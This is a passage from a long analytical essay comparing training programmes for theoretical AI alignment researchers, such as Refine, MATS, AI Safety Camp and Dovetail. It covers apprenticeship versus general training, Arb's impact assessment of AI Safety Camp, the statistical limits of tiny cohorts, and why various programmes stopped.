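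An apprentice, on the other hand, gets a problem whose difficulty someone has already estimated. Kosoy can choose one that a capable mathematician should be able to finish in a summer, and can check the proof. Someone looking for a new framing may spend the same summer unable to tell slow progress from none. Another argument for close supervision, from Wentworth, is that experienced researchers have habits they do not notice and so cannot explain, which newcomers pick up by watching them work and getting frequent feedback. He wanted to teach general skills this way, but the argument applies equally to a single agenda.

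### How many new ideas the field needs

The choice between teaching people how to do research and teaching them one agenda depends partly on whether the field needs more approaches. Adam Shimi set up Refine because he thought it needed far more. In April 2023 Roman Leventov, a software engineer with ten years' experience, disputed that view in the discussion under *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*.

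The letter is about what newcomers should learn. Leventov complained that much alignment research on LessWrong rests on intuitions and improvised concepts instead of established scientific theories, and that researchers therefore fail to build on one another's work. He thought people planning to do theory spent too long on machine-learning courses and too little on cognitive science. He also wanted seminars on the philosophy of science and research strategy. He argued that university students absorb these from their supervisors over several years, but participants in a programme of a few months cannot.

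In the comments, Leventov suggested that five to seven approaches to alignment, or even fewer, would be best given the field's resources and the time available. He expected developers to use several approaches together. Once they had more than three or four sound ones, these would cover nearly everything that matters about human values, and another would add little. He therefore thought new people should help finish existing approaches, though he still wanted originality in neighbouring subjects such as information security and governance.

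His argument depends on the approaches having different weaknesses. If each of four approaches misses a quarter of what matters, and the gaps are unrelated, all four miss the same thing only once in 256 cases. But if they share a mistaken assumption, they may all miss the same quarter, and a fifth approach based on that assumption will not help. Shimi worried that newcomers inherit such assumptions from their mentors. However, people who don't know the existing approaches can't tell which assumptions those approaches share, so Shimi's goal also requires some of the study that Leventov recommends. After Refine, Shimi concluded that participants should have seen more of the existing research earlier.

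A MATS organiser replied that the programme did not try to maximise originality either. It aimed for scholars to combine broad reading, deep technical knowledge and careful thought about how they know things. It already ran workshops on research strategy and taught builder-breaker as one way of developing original ideas. Leventov was pleased to hear that MATS was already doing most of what he had suggested. But the organiser saw some chance that alignment would need a radically new approach.

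Another commenter defended engineering experience, arguing that software engineers can test ideas quickly and find it harder to remain wrong. Leventov thought theorists would learn more efficiently from accounts of other people's mistakes. Refine had already tried something like the seminars he wanted but still missed its target.

### What the two models have produced

General training has produced one possible new agenda, that of Tamsin Leake, one of Refine's five participants. Wentworth's first trainee was Aysajan, a business-school academic with a doctorate in operations research. Wentworth called the arrangement an apprenticeship, but he taught general problem-solving and mostly avoided alignment. He chose no measure of success because he expected success to be obvious. Afterwards he reported that they had never properly established the planned routine of practising on hard problems.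 He thought he should have assigned problems at the start and left the choice of problem until later. Alex Altair came to a similar view after letting Dovetail's first fellows choose their own topics.

Wentworth used what he had learned at MATS. Participants there said the workshops were very valuable, but he did not know whether any of the skills lasted.

Kosoy's first attempt went worse. Sixteen people answered her offer and she accepted three, all of whom dropped out within a few months. She could not tell whether she was a poor mentor, had chosen the wrong people, had received no suitable applicants or had been unlucky. ALTER's first hire for the agenda also disappointed. Her later MATS scholars did better. They produced some small results, and one got a long-term position, which probably ended in 2025. The agenda's main early theorems are not evidence for her training, because they came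 from Kosoy herself and Alex Appel, who was probably the collaborator she described as having arrived "in a different way".

Apprenticeship has the better record of producing theorems. It has produced no new agendas, but Kosoy was not trying to produce any. Refine's record on long-term positions is at least as good, counting Leake's at Orthogonal and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's at Timaeus, though Gietelink Oldenziel was not a newcomer. The programmes are so small that one person's career choice can change the comparison.

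### Why the comparison is not clean

The two kinds of programme also admitted different people. Kosoy looked for mathematicians who had proved original theorems, while Shimi wanted people who would persist when confused. A mathematician who has already proved theorems is likely to prove more, whoever teaches them. Wentworth had planned to choose an apprentice almost at random so that he could repeat the experiment, but instead took someone bold enough to advertise for a mentor. Even within MATS, applicants answered questions set by particular mentors, according to *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022), so different mentors' scholars probably differed before the training began.

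The mentor matters as much as the teaching method. MATS's *Agent foundations* page lists only Kosoy as a mentor, so nobody can tell how its scholars would have done on the same agenda under someone else. Her results improved between the first offer and MATS, but by then another organisation was selecting and paying her scholars. Wentworth concluded that three people working full-time in one room concentrate far better than one person working alone with the same amount of his attention. Pay, hours and working alongside others could therefore explain differences that look like effects of the curriculum.

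A fair test would randomly assign applicants who were willing to accept either kind of training. Both groups would need the same pay, hours and supervision, with several mentors in each so that one unusually good teacher did not decide the result. The organisers would have to decide in advance which outcomes to measure and then wait some years, because an apprentice can prove a theorem long before anyone can recognise a new agenda. Reviewers would need to judge the work without knowing which training its author had received.

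Such a test would also have to be large. Suppose one person in five stays in theoretical research after one kind of training and two in five after the other. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the organisers would need about 80 people for each kind of training, far more than all the dedicated agent-foundations groups employ. A mentor with a few scholars could still try a smaller version, which would at least keep the mentor the same. They could draw lots to decide who spends the first month on builder-breaker and who starts at once on an assigned problem.

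## How to measure results when cohorts are tiny

Nobody has drawn lots in this way. Organisers usually ask participants what they thought of a programme, or count what they published and where they went next. Probably the most thorough public evaluation of a small alignment programme is Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin's assessment of AI Safety Camp, which Arb Research published in January 2024. The camp's organisers commissioned it.

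### From 101 participants to eight new researchers

Holton and Yagudin measured the camp's counterfactual effect by counting the people who became AI safety researchers but would not have done so without the camp. They reasoned that a short programme was unlikely to change how hard or how well someone worked years later, but might get them into the field.

They looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all held online and long enough ago for later work to have appeared. They also surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 people, about a tenth of them, replied.

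Of the 101, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something since, not counting their camp project or any follow-up to it. On the most optimistic assumption, the camp led all 21 to publish, a rate of 20.8 per cent. But some had already done research in AI or a related field and could easily have moved into safety by themselves. Excluding them leaves eight people (7.9 per cent) whose careers had plausibly changed direction.

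In the survey, four of the 24 respondents, or 16.7 per cent, said the camp had been pivotal in their starting alignment research. (Elsewhere the assessment gives the number as five, or 21 per cent.) Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. People with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to answer a survey about it, so Arb also calculated a minimum. If the camp changed no careers among those who didn't reply, the rate would be four in 249, or 1.6 per cent. Holton thought 7.9 per cent the most reasonable figure and was 70 per cent confident that a future camp would convert between 5 and 10 per cent of its participants.

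The organisers had proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Arb assumed about 100 participants. Dividing one by the other gives four possible costs per new researcher:

| Annual budget | 5 new researchers | 10 new researchers |
|---|---:|---:|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

Arb's headline estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher uses only the two middle results. It leaves out a cheap camp that does well and an expensive one that does badly, though nothing in the data makes either unlikely. At the minimum rate of 1.6 per cent, each new researcher would cost between $37,500 and $187,500.

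The calculation also combines the success rate of past camps with the cost of future ones. The $60,000 camp was the organisers' minimal version, and Arb had no evidence about how many people it would convert.

Even so, the findings changed Holton's mind. Holton had expected nearly all participants to have been heading for AI safety anyway, but found several clear exceptions. Arb named Fabien Roger of Redwood Research as typical of the eight and Alex Mallen of EleutherAI as the most impactful. Both organisations are known for experiments on language models. The count therefore covers the whole camp and doesn't show how many people the camp brought into theory.

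### What critics said about it

Some readers doubted that a firm would criticise a client. Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had also both attended the camp, and the assessment gives Leech as an example of a typical researcher the camp produced. Holton had no connection with the camp and investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment on a draft. Linda Linsefors replied that the organisers had asked for an honest evaluation, partly to test their own beliefs, and were unlikely to hire Arb again. One commenter thought this reduced the concern only a little, because people feel indebted to anyone who has paid them. Remmelt Ellen, the camp's other organiser, agreed that readers should be somewhat sceptical of the assessment. But Arb published its counts and assumptions, so a sceptic can redo the calculation with a lower rate.

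In the discussion under Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Jan Kulveit, who lectures at the Prague summer school, objected that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to be evaluated as one programme. Holton replied that this was why the main estimate used only three online camps with a similar format, and Leech added that the result probably didn't apply to the others. That answers the objection for past camps, but a donor in 2024 was deciding whether to fund a tenth camp. By then the camp relied on research leads, whose quality Oliver Habryka had doubted.

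Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, thought Arb was wrong to count converts, because MATS mostly tries to speed up people who would enter the field anyway. Arb's count also left out the experience that research leads gain from running a project. Kidd thought good research leads were the field's main shortage, so this experience could matter more than the eight converts. Holton agreed that it deserved a follow-up, and said that Arb had kept its estimate conservative by treating effects it could not measure as negligible.

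Thomas Kwa objected that a head count misleads because a few people do most of the valuable research. Suppose one camp produces eight ordinary researchers, and another produces three ordinary researchers and one who is worth twenty ordinary ones. The first camp has twice the head count, but the second has produced nearly three times as much value. Kwa wanted someone to assess the research that recent participants had gone on to do. Arb had deliberately avoided this because it is hard to say how much any piece of alignment research is worth, or even whether it makes AI safer.

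Linsefors accepted that exceptional people mattered and said some of the camp's alumni were exceptional, though it was less clear how far they would have got without the camp. She had asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni about this for a second report, which does not seem to have appeared. In May 2026, the author's page on LessWrong still showed only the January 2024 assessment by Holton and Yagudin.

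Readers also tried to turn the head count into an amount of research. Holton assumed that a new researcher does ten years of work and costs $30,000 to produce, which comes to 333 researcher-years per million dollars. Joel Becker pointed out that the Center for AI Safety, whose method Holton was borrowing, discounts each later year by 20 per cent, which makes ten years worth about 4.5. Holton applied the discount, assumed that only half the new researchers would become scientists, and got about 75. If they also take three years to enter the field, the figure falls to about 38, almost nine times lower than the first estimate, although no new data about participants had been added.

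### How much eight people can show

Even if Arb classified everyone correctly, eight is a small number, and luck could have made it five or twelve. A 95 per cent interval gives the range of true rates that fit such a result reasonably well. One standard version, the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of people and z is 1.96. For 8 out of 101, the interval runs from about 4 to 15 per cent, which is wider than Holton's range of 5 to 10. With the same two budgets, the cost of a new researcher could then be anything from $4,000 to $75,000. The 24 survey replies give an even less precise estimate, since four out of 24 is consistent with any true rate from 7 to 36 per cent.

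These intervals account only for chance. If four of the eight would have become researchers anyway, the rate falls to 4 per cent and the interval becomes about 2 to 10 per cent. Arb's judgement about four people therefore affects the estimate about as much as chance does.

Theory programmes have much smaller cohorts than this. Refine had no successes among its five participants. Suppose an incubator gives each participant a 10 per cent chance of starting a new research agenda, which would be a very good rate. The chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so most runs would produce no new agendas. Even with a true rate of 45 per cent, one run in twenty would produce none. If one counts Tamsin Leake's agenda as a success, Refine's result is one out of five, which is consistent with any true rate between 0.5 and 72 per cent.

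If each participant has a 10 per cent chance of success, an organiser would need 29 participants, or six cohorts of five, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one success. Comparing programmes is harder still. If one incubator has a success rate of 10 per cent and another 30 per cent, and each takes five people, the second will have no more successes than the first about a third of the time.

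Rare exceptional participants make the problem worse. If one participant in fifty is exceptional on average, a cohort of five has a 90 per cent chance of including none. A camp of 100 has a 13 per cent chance of including none and a 32 per cent chance of including three or more, so the same camp could look worthless one year and superb the next. Kwa was right that a head count misleads, but the total value of the research would fluctuate even more than the head count.

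A result from a tiny cohort can still be useful when the organiser knows what caused it. Adam Shimi learned more from watching where Refine's participants got stuck than from the score. Even one participant can reveal a gap in a reading list by explaining what they didn't understand.

### Ratings, posts, papers, jobs and grants

The quickest measure is satisfaction. ARENA, a five-week course in machine learning for AI safety, reported that its 27 participants in autumn 2025 rated their enjoyment 8.9 out of 10. AFFINE's participants gave 9.1 when asked how strongly they would recommend it. The questions differ, but when a coding course and a theory seminar both score about nine, a funder can learn little about either from the scores, which are more useful for spotting a badly run programme.

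Counting posts is easy and suits theory better than most measures do, because theorists publish much of their work on forums. In a 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 68 per cent of respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a LessWrong post. But an exercise in understanding someone else's theorem counts as much as a new theorem. Counting posts also rewards the habit that AFFINE's organisers had to interrupt halfway through their seminar.

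Acceptance at a conference adds a check on quality. According to MATS, 75 per cent of the scholars in a four-month extension in 2024 published their results in some form, and 57 per cent of those, or about 43 per cent of the cohort, had work accepted at a conference. This measure suits experiments and results such as CORAL's regret bounds. Few venues suit a new way of stating the alignment problem, so a low acceptance rate might reflect the subject rather than the people.

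All publication counts depend on when they are taken. In *Where do MATS alumni go*, an analysis of a survey from the third quarter of 2025, 75 per cent of the 20 respondents from the seventh cohort's extension had published something since MATS, but only 33 per cent of the 18 from the eighth had. The eighth cohort had had less time. An early count is even less informative for theorists, who may need years to publish.

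Jobs matter to funders because they suggest that someone outside the programme values its alumni. In the 2024 survey, 49 per cent of respondents were working or interning in alignment and another 29 per cent were doing independent alignment research. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, Chris Clay collected more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships and found that about 80 per cent of alumni were still in AI safety. Neither figure shows how many would be working in the field without these programmes.

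MATS's figure of 78 per cent also depends on who replied. The 72 respondents were 46 per cent of about 157 alumni. The true share would be 36 per cent if none of the others were doing alignment work and 90 per cent if all of them were, and it is presumably somewhere in between.

Few employers hire theorists, so a job count also depends on what those employers do. The camp's list of jobs held by its alumni, reprinted by Arb, covers 24 organisations but includes MIRI only once, for an internship. One of the MATS respondents described their work as "prosaic agent foundations" in MIRI's agent-foundations team. MIRI closed the team that June, so a survey a few months later might have recorded a worse outcome for someone whose research had not changed. A job count also includes as a success any theorist who gives up theory and takes a job running experiments.

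Later grants show that a funder was willing to pay for more work. Arb reports that follow-up projects from AI Safety Camp raised about $600,000, with a median of $20,000 in initial funding. The total is probably too low, because an alumnus pointed out under *Funding case AI Safety Camp* that the organisers' table left out his project's LTFF money. A grant can also reflect a mentor's reference more than the applicant's research. The LTFF's acceptance rate fell by about half after April 2023, so someone who finished a programme that summer had worse odds of getting a grant than an equally good researcher a year earlier.

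More than one programme can also claim the same success. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research, which he co-founded, would not exist without MATS. AI Safety Camp's list of alumni outcomes includes two founders and four employees of Apollo. If Apollo needed both programmes, each can truthfully say that Apollo would not exist without it, and adding up their claims counts Apollo twice. If either programme alone would have been enough, neither can say this, and the total omits Apollo.

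Kidd mentioned a possible remedy, the Shapley value from game theory. To calculate it, one imagines the programmes arriving in every possible order and averages what each adds when it arrives. If Apollo needed both programmes, all the credit goes to whichever arrives second, and if either would have been enough, it goes to whichever arrives first. Each programme arrives first in half the orders, so it gets half the credit in both cases. The arithmetic is simple, but one still has to know what would have happened without each programme.

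Surveys usually ask alumni what would have happened without the programme. In the MATS survey, 78 per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. MATS reported these two answers together, although they mean very different things. But 30 per cent would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen may well have found another route into the field.

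### Following the people who just missed a place

The best evidence of what would have happened without a programme comes from the applicants it almost accepted. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes, including MATS, PIBBSS and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison group or fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began, and only two gave the response rate for their surveys. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, noted that only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd replied that the camp had done so because its fundraising was going badly, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to. He added that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had investigated MATS's impact in detail but never published the results.

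Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design. Most programmes score applicants and accept those above a cutoff. People just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly equal in ability, so a later difference between them is probably due to the programme. An evaluator could use mostly public profiles to check who was working full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision. The programmes already hold the scores but would need applicants' consent or another lawful basis for using them.

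Evidence suggests that selection is imprecise enough for this to work. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of five cohorts, found that application data explained at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows. It also found that mentors who rated a fellow highly on one quality tended to rate them highly on all the others, so the ratings may reflect a general impression.

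Kidd objected that results would take too long when very capable AI might be only a few years away. He was also answering another commenter's more radical suggestion that MATS choose at random among its best applicants, but mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with. Thomas-Walters replied that urgency was a reason to use old applications, since nobody would have to change a cohort or wait for a new one to finish. His reply seems right for the larger programmes, which have years of applications on file.

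A commenter from ML4Good, which runs training courses in AI safety, raised a harder problem. A course for fifteen people exists mainly for the best three, who may achieve more than the other twelve combined, and those three are never near the admissions cutoff. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That may be true in experimental work, where they have many other options. Gifted theorists have fewer, so a programme might matter most to the people this design leaves out. The design would therefore be more useful for deciding whether to add five places than whether to run the programme at all.

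Small theory programmes would also have to pool their applicants. Alex Altair's first fellowship at Dovetail had only one near miss among the people he interviewed. Suppose several programmes ran ten rounds of selection between them, and each round supplied eight people just above the cutoff and eight just below it. If 32 of the 80 accepted applicants were doing theoretical research some years later, compared with 16 of the 80 rejected ones, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 6 to 34. That would be enough to show an effect, but not which programme caused it.

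Two things would bias the comparison. Some rejected applicants would get into another programme, which would make the first one look less useful than it was. Others might give up because of the rejection, which would make the programme look more useful than it was. Leech thought this was most likely for uncertain people, who need the encouragement most.

An eighteen-month follow-up is too short for theory. It would be sensible to check on both groups again after about five years, with success defined in advance and experts judging the work blind, as in a randomised test. Each person in both groups could submit the best thing they had written since applying. Kidd suggested a similar panel to assess what MATS fellows produce by the end of the programme, as a faster alternative to waiting.

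Expert readers can be wrong, however, especially before they have discussed a piece of work, as the *TASTE* test showed. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers. The average rating barely changed, but individual ratings often moved by more than a point out of ten, and one of the two junior researchers who did best had started out "below average". Each piece would therefore need several readers from different research agendas, who discussed it before settling on a mark. Hiding the authors' names would only partly work in a field this small, since anyone who knows the learning-theoretic agenda can guess who wrote a paper on infra-Bayesianism.

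The reading would not cost much. Three readers for each of 160 people would cost $96,000 at the $200 that Iliad planned to pay for a useful review. That is less than the stipends of six of Iliad's three-month fellows.

Researchers elsewhere have run studies of this kind. Thomas-Walters cites a 2018 study that compared early-career scientists just above and below the threshold for a grant, and a 2024 study of people who attended effective altruism conferences, which used a comparison group but not near misses. In AI safety training, ML4Good has come closest to such a study. After the audit, it published its own impact assessment, with a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and said it aimed to include a comparison group for its next cohort. The retrospectives from Refine, Dovetail and AFFINE follow only the people who got in.

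## Why some programmes stopped and others continued

Two other programmes were also short-lived. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, hosted a dozen philosophers for seven months in a fellowship that produced eighteen papers on subjects such as how to keep an AI system open to correction. Open Philanthropy paid for the fellowship, a workshop and some competition prizes with a $1,433,000 grant. A group called AI Plans ran the Moonshot Alignment Program, which asked people to spend up to five weeks on the hardest part of alignment. Its organiser reports in *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* that 298 people signed up and about 15 took part.

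| Programme | Length | Size | Known cost | Aim | Output | Repeated? | Organisers' stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI research workshops, 2012–18 | 2 days to 3 weeks | Often 9–12 | Unknown | Research, finding colleagues | Papers, several hires | 27 events | None |
| MIRI summer fellows, 2015–19 | 2–3 weeks | 14–30 | Unknown | Introduce newcomers to theory | Forum posts, some hires | Five editions | None |
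| AIRCS, 2018–20 | 4–5 days | About 15 | Unknown | Recruit programmers | Hires and interns | About eight a year | Lost its recruiting purpose |
| AI Safety Camp, 2018– | About 3 months, part-time | 130–150 at its largest | $600–3,000 per person | Let people try research | Papers, careers | 11 editions | Demand from early-career people |
| Refine, 2022 | 12 weeks | 5 | About $45,000 in stipends | New research agendas | About 25 posts, at most one agenda | No | Effort needed, MATS, other work |
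| ALTER's hire and prize, 2022–23 | About a year | 1 hire, 1 entry | $50,000 prize, not awarded | Find colleagues for Kosoy | No winner | No | Hire less successful than hoped |
| Kosoy's internship, planned 2023 | Short stay in Israel | Unknown | Unknown | Train people in her agenda | Never ran | No | War |
| Kosoy's mentorship, planned 2025 | 3 months | 2–4 | Unknown | Train people in her agenda | Never ran | No | Lack of funding |
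| CORAL, 2025– | Ongoing | 2–3 | About $400,000 a year | Develop Kosoy's agenda | Papers | Continuing | Has funding until about the end of 2027 |
| Dovetail, 2024– | 10 weeks to 7 months | 4 at first | $60,000 for the first cohort | Research on agent structure | Posts, later a paper | Yes | First cohort went well |
| Prague summer school, 2018– | 4 days | Unknown | Unknown | Introduce alignment | Lectures, contacts | Sixth due in 2026 | None |
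| ILIAD and Carnegie Mellon conferences, 2024– | 5–7 days | 30 to about 120 | Unknown | Connect theorists | Proceedings, contacts | Yes | None |
| Iliad's Intensive and fellowship, 2026– | 4 weeks; 3 months | 16 in first Intensive | $5,000 per student; $18,000 per fellow | Teach theory, then mentor | Teaching materials | Yes | Short timelines, strong applicants |
| AFFINE, 2026– | 1 month | 30 | $179,520 budget | Understand the core problems | None required | Second planned | Good response, neglected work |
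| LTFF grants, 2017–26 | Often 3–12 months | Over 820 grants | Just under $35 million | Varied | Varied | Closed | Managers had better uses for their time |
| CAIS fellowship, 2023 | 7 months | 12 | At most $1,433,000 | Bring in philosophers | 18 papers | No later cohort listed | None |
| Moonshot, 2025 | Up to 5 weeks | About 15 | Unknown | Attempt the hard problem | Mostly contacts | Organiser plans another | Late start, poor organisation |

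This section covers only programmes that left a written record. There are so few that almost any explanation will fit several of them. The exceptions to an explanation therefore matter more than the number of programmes it fits.

How a programme ended also matters. Refine stopped by choice after its organiser saw the results. Kosoy's two programmes stopped before anyone had taken part, so they provide no evidence about whether her teaching plan was good. AFFINE did not follow its first seminar with the planned eleven-month fellowship, but its organisers still want to run one. Other programmes changed form. AI Safety Camp moved online and replaced established mentors with research leads. Altair's camp team became a paid fellowship. ALTER's attempt to hire a colleague for Kosoy led to a project in the United States and then to CORAL, an organisation for the research the hire was meant to support,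 so simply counting the attempt as a closure would be misleading.

### Lack of money

Lack of money explains why some programmes never began, but it is a weaker explanation for why others stopped. Kosoy gave it as the reason for cancelling the 2025 mentorship programme, and AFFINE's private funder paid for a month when the organisers had hoped for a year. CAIS had up to $119,000 per philosopher but lists no later cohort. MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, but did not revive its summer fellowship.

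AI Safety Camp nearly ran out of money several times but continued, partly because it can scale down. The smallest version of the eleventh edition listed on Manifund costs a twentieth of the largest. AFFINE could not have cut its costs that far while housing and feeding thirty people in a chateau. The camp also had alumni who could donate and organisers willing to work unpaid, which a new programme cannot count on.

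Shimi did not mention money when he closed Refine, but he may have expected a second cohort to be hard to fund after FTX collapsed. Conjecture's budget for 2023, or a rejected application, would show whether this affected his decision. If Shimi had turned down an offer of funding, that would support his own account.

Kosoy's explanation, "lack of funding", is also incomplete because it omits whom she asked and why they refused. A refusal can reveal little about a training plan, as ALTER's experience shows. In 2024, SFF gave ALTER a small early grant but nothing in its main round. ALTER reported that one evaluator had said Israel was not a priority country and another had found organisations with several aims harder to assess. Kosoy's applications and the replies would show whether funders had doubts about the mentorship programme itself.

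### Organisers who would rather do research

Shimi is the clearest case of an organiser who preferred research. He thought his own work was more important than training people and that others were better at training. After 2020, MIRI's leaders also wanted to spend their time looking for a new research plan, but they never gave this as a reason for ending the fellowship.

Linsefors also went back to research, but AI Safety Camp continued with Ellen and Kralisch. Its donation page says the organisers were "missing someone like Linda" and would look for a third person if they raised more than $40,000. Altair, by contrast, wrote in *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that after Dovetail's first three months he leaned slightly more towards leading researchers and doing less research himself. He had no result of his own yet, so he had less to give up than Shimi, who believed he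 had a promising plan.

An organiser's preference for research therefore seems to end a programme mainly when nobody else can take over.

### Dependence on one person

Nobody else could easily have taken over Refine, because Shimi was both its only organiser and its only regular mentor. The Moonshot programme also relied heavily on its organiser, who promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants and then found that no teammate had the time, interest, technical knowledge and communication skills to write it. At twenty minutes each, 298 replies would take almost a hundred hours. A teammate's custom reviewing software needed several days of repairs, and writing the research guides was much harder than expected. The programme began two weeks late, and most of the people who had signed up did not take part.

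But dependence on one person does not always end a programme. AI Safety Camp has relied on Ellen for nearly all its fundraising, and his commitment may be why it still exists. Linsefors puts its chance of closing without someone like him at 50 per cent a year, which would give it a one in eight chance of lasting three years. Having more people does not always save a programme either, as MIRI and CFAR had several people who could run workshops and still stopped running them.

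Kosoy did not find a replacement but reduced the workload by mentoring through MATS and PIBBSS, while Altair began sharing Dovetail's leadership with Harwood. Both programmes still depend on their founders, but the founders have less to do.

### A larger programme taking over

Only Shimi gave this as a reason, and it describes what he believed in 2022 better than what happened later. MATS (2026) was large, supporting 87 fellows with more than 50 mentors that winter. But the talks it highlighted included work on uncovering hidden behaviours in language models, which doesn't replace an incubator for new theories of alignment.

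PIBBSS came closer to what Shimi wanted, because it kept bringing in people from distant fields. *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024* describes Matthew Clarke, who moved from biomedical research to studying the internal features of neural networks, and Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematics professor who worked on singular learning theory. Both brought skills from other fields to established lines of research, whereas Refine's participants were meant to start their own.

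Kosoy sent her applicants to larger programmes as an alternative, first to MATS and later to PIBBSS. But she had already postponed or cancelled her own plans by then, so this doesn't show that the larger programmes were the reason.

Dovetail, ILIAD and AFFINE all began in 2024 or later, as MATS grew, and AI Safety Camp continued. This suggests that MATS had not made small theory programmes unnecessary. In the discussion of Remmelt and Linsefors's appeal, one commenter called MATS and similar programmes "way too tiny" for the field's needs. About four of the six members of the commenter's interpretability team had attended the camp, which is evidence of its value to experimental work rather than to theory. A direct test of Shimi's reason would require knowing where people who would have applied to a second Refine went, and whether they started new agendas there.

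### Too little time for theory

None of the organisers gave a programme's length as the reason for ending it. The shortest events, including the four-day Prague school and the week-long conferences, are among the most durable. They can keep running because nobody expects participants to finish any research. The CAIS fellowship, one of the longest programmes in the table, has no known second cohort.

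Programme length has more to do with what organisers expected and how they judged the results. Altair extended his fellowship by four months because the fellows spent most of the first three learning the background. Refine's participants understood alignment deeply only near the end, just before Shimi assessed whether they had formed new agendas. Shimi blamed poor selection and teaching more than the programme's length, but another three months might have changed his assessment. Testing this would require following similar cohorts for different lengths of time.

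The CAIS fellowship is evidence that conceptual work can produce papers in less than a year. In February 2023, Elliott Thornley published a draft on whether rational agents must follow certain rules, followed in October by another with three theorems about designing an AI that people can shut down. But the fellows were trained philosophers who already knew how to write papers and only had to learn a new subject. Many newcomers to agent foundations must learn the subject, the mathematics and how to do research all at once.

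### The pandemic and the war

Outside events mainly stopped programmes that required travel. The pandemic interrupted AIRCS, whose participants flew to California, but AI Safety Camp moved online and continued. MIRI's research workshops had already ended in 2018, before the pandemic.

The pandemic may also have influenced MIRI less directly. In its account of 2020, MIRI says researchers who moved to rural areas and lived together found they tested ideas faster and changed direction more often. Their biggest change was to give up the research begun in 2017, for which AIRCS had recruited people. The pandemic and the failure of the research were therefore not entirely separate causes. MIRI was already disappointed with its concrete results in December 2019, so it might have made the same decision later without the move. Internal assessments from early 2020 would show how close it was to that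 decision.

The war that began in October 2023 also had uneven effects. According to *Agent foundations track in MATS*, Kosoy postponed the internship because it would have brought people to Israel. ALTER paused its local AI safety reading group and shared working days, and its work with the Israeli government almost stopped. Yet the mathematical research continued in the United States, and Kosoy prepared to mentor at MATS that winter. The 2025 mentorship programme would have been online except for a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe, so the war alone would not necessarily have prevented it.

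Of the six explanations, dependence on an organiser who wants to do something else best explains why Refine stopped, and lack of money best explains why the mentorship programme was cancelled. Neither explains all of MIRI's closures. MIRI gave no reason for ending the summer fellowship, and CAIS has not said why there was no second cohort, so any explanation of those two is a guess.

### Whether stopping after one cohort is a failure

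A pilot that ends after one cohort may still have been worth funding. Suppose each cohort of a new programme costs one unit, and the programme has a one in four chance of working. If it works, each cohort is worth three units, and if it doesn't, each is worth nothing. A funder who commits to five cohorts spends five units and expects 3.75 in return, a loss of 1.25. A funder who pays for one cohort, learns whether the programme works and funds the other four only if it does has a three in four chance of stopping after the first, but expects to spend two units for the same return, a gain of 1.75.

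Real pilots are less informative than this, because a good incubator with five participants can easily have no successes. Suppose that happens 59 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, and that the funder then stops. Suppose also that bad programmes never look good. The expected gain falls to about 0.57 units, because the funder often abandons a programme that works. A pilot is still worth running on these assumptions, but its organiser should look for better evidence than the number of successes.

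Shimi had better evidence, because he had watched where participants got stuck. He had also come to doubt the programme's aim. His decision to stop was reasonable on that evidence, though someone who still believed in the aim could have used the same findings to design a better second cohort.

One cohort may also be enough if its members can continue the work without the programme. CAIS wanted to encourage AI safety research within academic philosophy. By late 2023 its fellows had organised several workshops, raised $50,000 for another, and arranged a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies*. Philosophers with university posts can keep working on the subject after a fellowship ends, whereas an independent theorist may need another grant within months.

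The argument against stopping a programme is that its organisers take their experience with them when they leave. In January 2025 AI Safety Camp's organisers warned that if they didn't raise enough money they would probably take on other commitments, making it much harder to reassemble the team even if funding improved. By their count, alumni had taken at least 43 jobs in AI safety and started at least ten organisations, and projects begun at the camp had received at least $1.4 million in grants. These totals don't show what would have happened without the camp, but they suggest that the organisers had learned how to help people into the field.

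The Moonshot programme shows how inexperience can cause problems. Its organiser discovered how slow it is to review applications when nearly 300 people were already waiting, whereas AI Safety Camp's organisers had already handed that work to research leads. Next time, the Moonshot organiser plans to allow at least three months for preparation, offer personal feedback to only the first 50 applicants and begin with a simple reading list. These lessons will be most useful if the same person runs another programme or others read the account.

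People who move between programmes do carry some experience with them. AFFINE's mentors included Linsefors from AI Safety Camp, Demski from MIRI, Kulveit from the Prague school, and Kosoy. But mentors don't necessarily know how an earlier programme chose its participants or spent its money. To prepare for their second seminar, AFFINE's organisers planned to study MIRI's workshops and Wentworth's training at MATS. They can read what Wentworth thought worked and failed. For MIRI's summer fellowship, they will find schedules, posts and hires, but no explanation of why it ended, so they cannot tell whether MIRI had stopped believing in the format or no longer had time for it.

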